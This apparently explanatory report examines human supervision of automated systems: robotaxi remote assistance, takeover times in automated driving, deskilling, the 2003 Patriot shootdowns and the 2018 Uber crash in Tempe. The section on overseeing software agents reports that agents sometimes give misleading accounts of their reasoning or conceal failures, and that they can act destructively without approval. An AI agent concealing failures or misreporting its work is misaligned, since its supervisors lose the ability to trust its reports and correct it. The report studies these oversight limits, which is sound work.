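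Under the fan-out formula, one person can cover 43 cars if each car's neglect time is 42 times its interaction time. If each contact took 30 seconds, the assistants could keep up as long as each car asked for help no more than about once every 21 minutes. Outsiders can't check how close the companies come to that limit, because all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

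This arrangement gives the first of the supervisor's four steps, noticing, to the car. Nobody has to scan 43 screens, but if the car doesn't detect that it is in trouble, it sends no request, and there may be nobody watching. The remote assistant's answer to a request can also be wrong. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, even though the car is able to reject advice.

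Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. These measures are better suited to predictable demand, such as on a busy Friday evening, than to a sudden hailstorm, when the cars are already on the road with people inside.

### Following several software agents

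Someone who supervises AI agents has to find problems in a mass of text, whereas a remote assistant looking at a road can often see what is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists what the supervisor would need to follow: an agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses and the instructions it gives them, its exchanges with other components, and the work it produces. Agents generate all this faster than a person can review it, and it is scattered across components that can change or disappear.

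Suppose an agent writes 50 words a second, or 3,000 a minute. A person who reads 250 words a minute could read one-twelfth of its output, or one-sixtieth of the output of five such agents. Summaries would shorten the reading, but the supervisor would then depend on whatever wrote them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their reasoning or conceal failures.

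Agents that work together can also fail in ways that are not visible in any single log. One agent may fail to pass on information that another needs, even though each otherwise does its own part correctly. The fan-out model treats supervision as a series of visits to separate machines. A supervisor who visited every agent in turn and read each log carefully could still miss such a fault, because detecting it requires considering two logs together.

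The formula does show why people who run many agents are likely to skim. If an agent works for 20 minutes and a careful review of the result takes 10, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3. Someone who wants to keep ten agents busy has to finish each review in about two minutes and 13 seconds. If they reviewed carefully and let finished agents wait, most of the extra agents would add nothing. The paper reports that experienced developers already take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes automated tests. These shortcuts save time when the agent has interpreted the task correctly, but if it hasn't, the plan may still look sensible and the tests may check the wrong thing.

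Letting agents wait for their supervisor is safe only if they stop before doing harm. An agent that acts without approval may delete the wrong files in its third minute of work, and its supervisor can't know in advance how long it can safely be left alone (its neglect time). Requiring agents to ask permission makes them pause before acting, but five agents that each ask 20 times an hour produce 50 requests in half an hour. After that many requests, Anthropic's testers, who each had only one agent, caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

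## Taking over when the automation fails

After a supervisor notices a failure, taking over is harder if the work can't be paused. A programmer who sees an AI agent deleting the wrong files can stop it and then spend an hour working out what happened, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm has to fly the aircraft immediately while finding out why the autopilot disconnected.

A takeover is the move from monitoring to acting after automation fails or reaches its limits. Takeovers tend to happen in difficult conditions, because automation handles ordinary conditions and fails in unusual ones. The person then has to do a harder version of a task they have mostly stopped doing.

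### What a passive monitor lacks

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who only monitor a process are badly prepared to take it over. She argued that they lack practised manual skill, working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.

Manual skill is largely a sense of how much to do and when. Shower water takes a few seconds to respond to the tap, so people using an unfamiliar shower turn the tap too far, get scalded, and turn it too far back. Someone who uses the shower every day turns the tap to the right place and waits. Similarly, experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while beginners make it swing above and below the target.

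This sense of amount and timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. The resulting swings make it hard for the operator to tell whether the plant is still faulty or their own last correction was too large.

Control can also suffer within a single trip, before drivers' skills have had time to fade. Steering normally depends on a close link between where drivers look and how they move their hands, and automatic steering breaks that link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who had just taken over from automatic steering swerved further and came closer in time to a collision.

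An operator uses working knowledge to invent a response to a problem that no manual covers. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results. People therefore retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, most of whom will have retired by now, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

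Bainbridge called the operator's running picture of the process "working storage". It consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. A waterworks operator might expect the fourth tank to need attention at about ten o'clock and plan to keep the spare pump free until then. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been monitoring an automated system and has to act at once starts without that preparation.

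Practice can maintain skill and knowledge, but the operator has to build situation awareness again on each occasion. A pilot who trained in a simulator last week may fly very well by hand and still not know which way the aircraft was turning when the autopilot disconnected.

Some operators seem to have understood the risk of losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

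### Time needed and time available

Whether these gaps matter depends on how soon someone must act. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, so that nobody has to take over. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

An aircraft has to keep flying while the pilot works out what has failed. Pilots can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it needs no thought. For example, a pilot who loses the airspeed reading can set a memorised nose angle and engine power, then look for the cause. This works only for kinds of failure that someone foresaw and trained for.

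Some failures develop too quickly for an operator to take over. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised water nuclear reactor, where a failure can develop within a few seconds. She concluded that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Cars are an awkward case, since a car can stop but needs time and distance to do it. The lane-centring car at the roadworks has 150 metres in which to stop from 30 metres a second. If it can slow by 8 metres a second every second, its stopping distance is

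speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 30² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres

The driver therefore has to start braking within the first 94 metres, which take 3.1 seconds. The other 1.9 of the original five seconds are useful only for steering, and only if the neighbouring lane is free. A successful takeover might go like this:

| Stage | Time it takes | Time since the drift began | Distance to the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
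| Detection: the driver notices the drift | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 126 m |
| Re-orientation: the driver checks the road and mirrors, and realises the car will not correct itself | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 96 m |
| Choice: the driver decides to brake, because the next lane is occupied | 0.5 s | 2.3 s | 81 m |
| Action: the driver moves a foot to the pedal and brakes hard | 0.5 s | 2.8 s | 66 m |

The car stops 10 metres short of the barrier. The times for each stage are only illustrative, but they show how small the margin is. If re-orientation takes two seconds instead of one and the other stages are unchanged, the car hits the barrier at about 65 kilometres an hour.

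### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, close to the total in the table.

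The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds across conditions. Drivers within a condition also differed. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In the slowest condition, where drivers had a 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds.

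Safety depends more on the slow drivers than on the average one. Suppose drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of one second, and their times have the long tail of slow responses that is usual for people. Nearly three in ten would then miss the 3.1-second limit for braking in front of the barrier. About 3% would still not have reacted when the car hit it.

A quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. When drivers had more time, they took an average of 1.35 seconds longer, probably because they used it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. In some experiments that gave drivers little time, they responded quickly but dangerously, for example by braking or steering violently. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another considered ten seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to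 recommend a safe figure because crashes may come from extreme cases that don't show up in averages, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds to takeover time. In the barrier example, that delay would turn a stop with 10 metres to spare into a crash at nearly 80 kilometres an hour. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Many of the experiments tested each person more than once, so the overall average understates how long a real supervisor would take if their car failed only once a year and each failure was like the first.

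Supervisors on the loop also have to notice the failure themselves, a disadvantage that these averages mostly leave out. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car detected the problem and issued a takeover request. In experiments that compared drivers with and without a request, those without one took about 0.6 seconds longer. Even they had an event on the road to react to, whereas the first sign of a real failure may be a slight drift. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded.

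Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so some drivers may have felt less urgency and responded more slowly than they would on a road. The 2.72 seconds is best read as a typical time for an awake person who gets a clear signal. It is weak evidence of how long a supervisor needs when the automation fails silently.

### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found in test-track experiments at the carmaker Volvo that drivers could watch an obstacle approach and still do nothing. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later timed the reactions of the 76 drivers who had needed to act to avoid a crash.

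Each driver supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The obstacle was a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car. Drivers could glimpse it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before reaching it, until the vehicle in front hid it again. That vehicle then swerved and revealed the obstacle about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

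The drivers were unusually well prepared. Sixteen had read detailed instructions, and the other 60 had taken a course on the system's limits, including its inability to detect objects on the road. All received reminders if they looked away too much. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Given the sample size, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Requiring hands on the wheel did not help in the experiment that tested it, where 9 of the 30 drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it.

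Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to act. They had completed the supervisor's first step by seeing the object, but they had not understood that they had to respond to it themselves, and a reminder to watch the road cannot correct that mistake.

Drivers naturally wait to see what the car will do, because a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't, but waiting makes it harder to stop in time. At 70 kilometres an hour, with an obstacle 60 metres away, a driver who brakes immediately can stop with a fairly gentle deceleration of about 3 metres per second squared. After one second of waiting, the required deceleration is nearly 5. After two seconds it is about 9, which is roughly the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. A driver who waits until the car has clearly failed may therefore be unable to stop before reaching the obstacle.

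The evidence about expectation is weaker because the researchers asked drivers about it after the event. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag may say "I trusted the car" partly to explain their own behaviour. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, but crashing could have influenced some of their ratings. The other 25 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle, so trust alone did not determine who crashed.

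A related analysis, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), looked for behaviour before the emergency that could predict who would crash. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had given little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. These drivers may have looked less because they already expected the car to cope, or looking less may have made them miss chances to learn what it was doing.

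People facing an inflatable car on a test track, with a safety driver in the back seat, may reasonably assume that nobody will let them get hurt, so the crash rate on a public road could be lower. The main finding, which does not depend on the exact rate, is that some people who know a system's limits and are looking directly at an obstacle it cannot handle still wait for it to act.

### Whether skills fade

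Half an hour was too short for the Volvo drivers to forget how to steer. Skill loss happens more slowly, and people discuss it more often than they measure it.

Aviation has the longest record of concern about skill loss. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites reports dating back to 1980 of pilots losing manual and decision-making skills, but gives no figures for the loss. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

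This suggests that hand skills may last longer than Bainbridge feared, and that working knowledge is the greater concern. But Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began relying on automation, so they could not directly measure what the pilots had lost. Some of the pilots may never have been good at the tasks they struggled with.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was switched on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction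 and the three months after.

In unassisted examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 before the tool arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

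Something other than the AI tool could have caused part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A heavier workload, for example, may have led doctors to search less carefully. The study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from the later period, counting assisted ones, which is 74% more than from the earlier period. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

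If the tool was responsible, it may have changed the doctors' habits rather than "deskilled" them. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when none could appear, much as the Volvo drivers waited for the car to brake. A change of habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either would be equally bad for a patient examined without AI.

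Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was on. If that gain and the 6-point loss both applied at the same clinic, patients as a group would be worse off only if the tool was off for more than 57% of examinations. Patients could therefore benefit overall even if the tool left doctors less prepared to work without it.

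For other professions that work with AI, the evidence is mostly indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, but it is a position paper with no new measurements. It cites developers' self-reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The connectivity findings don't test whether people can still write without the model. The self-reports can show that the worry is common, but Casner's findings on pilots are a reason not to treat lack of practice as proof of lost skill.

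According to the same paper, people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skills they would need to take over. Before-and-after studies of experts will miss this problem. All 19 of the Polish doctors had at least eight years' experience, so their results don't show how a trainee who has always had the marks on the screen would perform without them.

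## Two fatal cases: Patriot missiles in 2003 and a test car in 2018

Unlike experiments, accident investigations examine how people doing their ordinary work handle failures that no researcher chose or timed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In both cases, people whose job included catching the automated system's mistakes missed one.

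### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer identifies each one, largely from the way it flies. The operators see these identifications as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review described in 2005. Patriot also sends a coded radio query, called IFF (for "identification friend or foe"), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop.

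In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and all nine apparently succeeded. The other two brought down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of how Patriot operators came to make these mistakes.

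Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were errors. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, so Patriot mistakenly fired on about one friendly flight in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot's computer probably misidentified more than two aircraft, since the count leaves out any false targets that operators recognised in time.

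The crews also had a reason to fire readily, because many people on the ground could die if they hesitated over a real missile. That risk can justify a lenient response criterion despite the extra false alarms.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly toward them. The system queried the object by IFF and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

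The computer had already used the missing IFF answer as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the missing answer gave the Patriot crew no independent confirmation of the computer's conclusion. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show, and this fault misled both the computer and the Patriot crew.

The battery could not check for the unencrypted code that coalition aircraft also answered to, because nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. Much of the battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thinks a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

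The crew could also have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley says less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. A minute might have been enough time to call the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would not. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal calls these operators "newly trained" and the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, which could both be true.

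The crew launched the missile themselves, so this was not purely a failure of on-the-loop supervision. Kahn and colleagues note that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the friendly-fire incidents and that an operator confirmed the target. Requiring a person's approval did little good when the person had almost no information beyond what the computer had already used.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

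On 2 April, radar interference created the false track of a ballistic missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre. The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, which carries its own radar, searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on an F/A-18 flying back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

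This looks like mode confusion, the kind of error that may have contributed to the Airbus crash near Strasbourg. The precaution made it more likely, because it meant that an order to get ready would trigger a launch. But the US Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News, states that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests a more deliberate decision. If they meant to fire, they understood the mode and were wrong only about the target. Neither account describes anyone recognising that the incoming missile did not exist.

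Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair and calls it hindsight bias. He believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, and he points out that they did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Army's vigilance project found

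In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to get vigilance at the right moment from people whose job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Its staff spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

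They found that trust in Patriot had grown well beyond what its record justified. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was convinced that Patriot had done well against Iraqi Scud missiles, and its air defence units learned to trust the system "without question". Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this.

Crews trained largely by drilling routines until they could perform them smoothly, and the Army's evaluations rewarded them for it, but they had little practice at deciding whether the computer was right. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed for situation awareness. It also said that operators had to keep track of everything in the air,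 friendly and hostile.

The Army's staffing practices made this worse. It tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at batteries and battalion headquarters, and it moved them on before they became proficient. After 1991, it also reduced the amount of training and the experience level of its crews.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set out the project's two main recommendations in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. The Army should redefine the operators' role to give them meaningful oversight and reconsider how much expertise the job requires. They define "positive human control" as a decision to fire or not to fire that comes from conscious problem solving rather than from going along with the computer.

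Despite the project's name, the shootdowns are weak evidence about vigilance. A vigilance failure, in Mackworth's sense, is an observer's failure to notice a signal. Both crews saw the hostile track and responded to it, but they missed the computer's error, which the icons on the screen could not show. Long uneventful shifts may still have contributed. Hawley interprets the general's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to rebuild their situation awareness after hours of having little need for it.

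The Army later tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults from the war. In that test, which ended in 2006, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The crews' training had again fallen short of its goals, so it is unclear from the test whether the software or the training was more to blame.

### Undertrained crews or badly developed software

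Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The operators have the authority to overrule the computer, but they don't know enough to use that authority.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the accidents to decisions made long before operators used the systems. He argues that the US military usually develops software by a "waterfall" process, in which it fixes the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. The people who will use the software have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Ding quotes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

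Poor contact with users had already contributed to deaths in 1991. A timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for long periods without restarting it. Crews did, and a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

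Ding explains why faults that testers had found were still in the system in 2003. Patriot radars had locked on to friendly aircraft often enough that pilots feared flying near them. During the war, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery, but nobody was hurt. Software development also helps to explain why the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado.

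The automatic mode's origin can also explain its limits. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace where operators have more need to intervene, but the mode gave them few chances to do so.

Hawley's account better explains what the crews did, including why the crew that shot down the Tornado fired without waiting and why a tactical director might not have known what "ready" would do. Neither account explains the communications equipment that was still in transit or the fault in the Tornado. Ding treats Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft as central and attributes the technology to Raytheon, the main contractor. In the Tornado's case, however, the Ministry of Defence found that the battery's equipment for encrypted IFF queries was working throughout.

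The main disagreement is whether better crews would have helped. Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer. If the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, he is probably right. If they had a minute, a crew trained to doubt the system could have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, knowing what the order would do might have been enough to prevent the shootdown, but so might a console that made the order's effect obvious.

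The accounts overlap more than this contrast suggests. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's reports, and Hawley also complains about the waterfall process. Bad procurement can introduce a fault that a badly trained crew is unable to catch. Hawley's case is somewhat stronger as a forecast, since he warned the Army in 1992 about using automatic mode in the way it later did, while Ding selected his accidents after they had happened. Ding's one contrasting case is software, developed with constant feedback from users, that helped plan the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. It performed well, but only over 17 days and in a very different job.

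### The same automation in the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships, with nearly the same automated functions. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to see what difference organisation and training make. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default. On Aegis ships, several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do it alone, and a Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. Similar technology evidently does not lead all its users to trust it in the same way.

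It is less clear that the Navy's approach is safer. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats at the time, misread the data and reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had trusted incorrect information from their computer.

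The display may have made the mistake easy to make. Ding reports that an engineer on the Aegis project had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitude readings, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Alternatively, the system may have reassigned the airliner's tracking number, in which case sailors who asked about the old number would have received the altitude of an American aircraft that was landing. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, so extra time did not ensure that operators understood the situation.

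The comparison doesn't show which organisation makes fewer mistakes. That would require knowing how many ambiguous aircraft each had faced, and a ship in the Persian Gulf meets different traffic from a battery in Kuwait. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster and may be cautious because of it. Aegis's one error killed nearly a hundred times as many people as Patriot's two because the aircraft it shot down carried far more people, so the death tolls don't measure how well either system was supervised.

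### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

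| Time before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Had not yet detected her | Looked down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, not moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle, not moving | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
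| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, not moving | Still looking down |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognised an emergency | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
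| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Gave up control | Began to steer |

The software tracked an object for more than five seconds without identifying that it was crossing the road. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, so it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and had to predict her path afresh. It usually predicted that she was standing still or moving along the next lane.

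When the car finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. At the start of the delay, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, roughly the distance it needed to stop if it braked as hard as the road allowed.

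The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes would receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Uber told investigators that its own revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

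Uber thus relied on the operator in the situations that its software handled worst. Its rules required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

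The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. But the camera footage can't establish why she looked away, and she may simply have found the show more interesting than the road. Her distraction was not a vigilance decrement in the strict sense, because she had put the phone by the console before the drive began, so her attention did not have to fade first.

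The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. To avoid it at 45 miles an hour, she had to start braking as hard as possible about 1.1 seconds before the car reached Herzberg. If she took 2.7 seconds to respond, the average in Zhang and colleagues' pooled experiments, she had to see Herzberg about 3.8 seconds ahead. Herzberg appears on the dashboard video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably better than the video suggests. An operator with her foot over the brake might also react faster than average. The NTSB's conclusion is therefore reasonable, although the operator had less time to spare than the 5.6 seconds between the first detection and the impact suggest. The alert came only a fifth of a second before the impact, too late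 to help her.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time. Real colleagues influence each other. Each may relax because the other is watching, but few people would stream a television show beside a co-worker. Uber also rarely checked its recordings from a camera that faced the operator.

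The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, and only the operator was prosecuted. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. As in the Patriot case, where the tactical director was reprimanded, the person penalized was someone close to the controls.

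### How much an accident can prove

The supervisors in Iraq and Tempe failed at different steps. The Patriot crews were watching their screens, but they lacked the situation awareness to doubt the computer and had little time to build it. If they had looked harder, they would have seen the same wrong icon. The Uber operator probably had enough time, but she was looking at her phone. Teaching her how the software classified objects would have been little use while she wasn't watching.

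Neither case shows how often supervisors fail. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. To estimate the operators' reliability, investigators would need to know how many dangerous mistakes the software made on those trips, how many of them the operators corrected, and how often operators looked away when nothing went wrong. Accident reports leave out most of this because investigators start from a failure and work backwards.

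Working backwards from an accident also makes it hard to rank the causes. The Tornado would probably have survived if its IFF transponder had worked, and it might have survived even without a working transponder if the Patriot crew had waited longer to fire. Investigators who call the transponder or the crew's decision the main cause are partly judging which would have been easier or fairer to change.

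Uber's engineers limited the test car's automatic braking because they assumed that an operator would step in when the software could not cope. The crash showed that this assumption could fail, but a single accident cannot show how often.

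## Measures that help supervisors, and how far they help

Some measures help supervisors do their existing job, through breaks, alarms, tests, training or better displays. Others change the job, either by giving supervisors more of the work or by no longer relying on anyone to watch all the time.

### Shorter watches

Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, so shorter watches are an obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement. European airports have to use them under an EU rule quoted in *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the research centre CASRA. Cabin baggage screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them.

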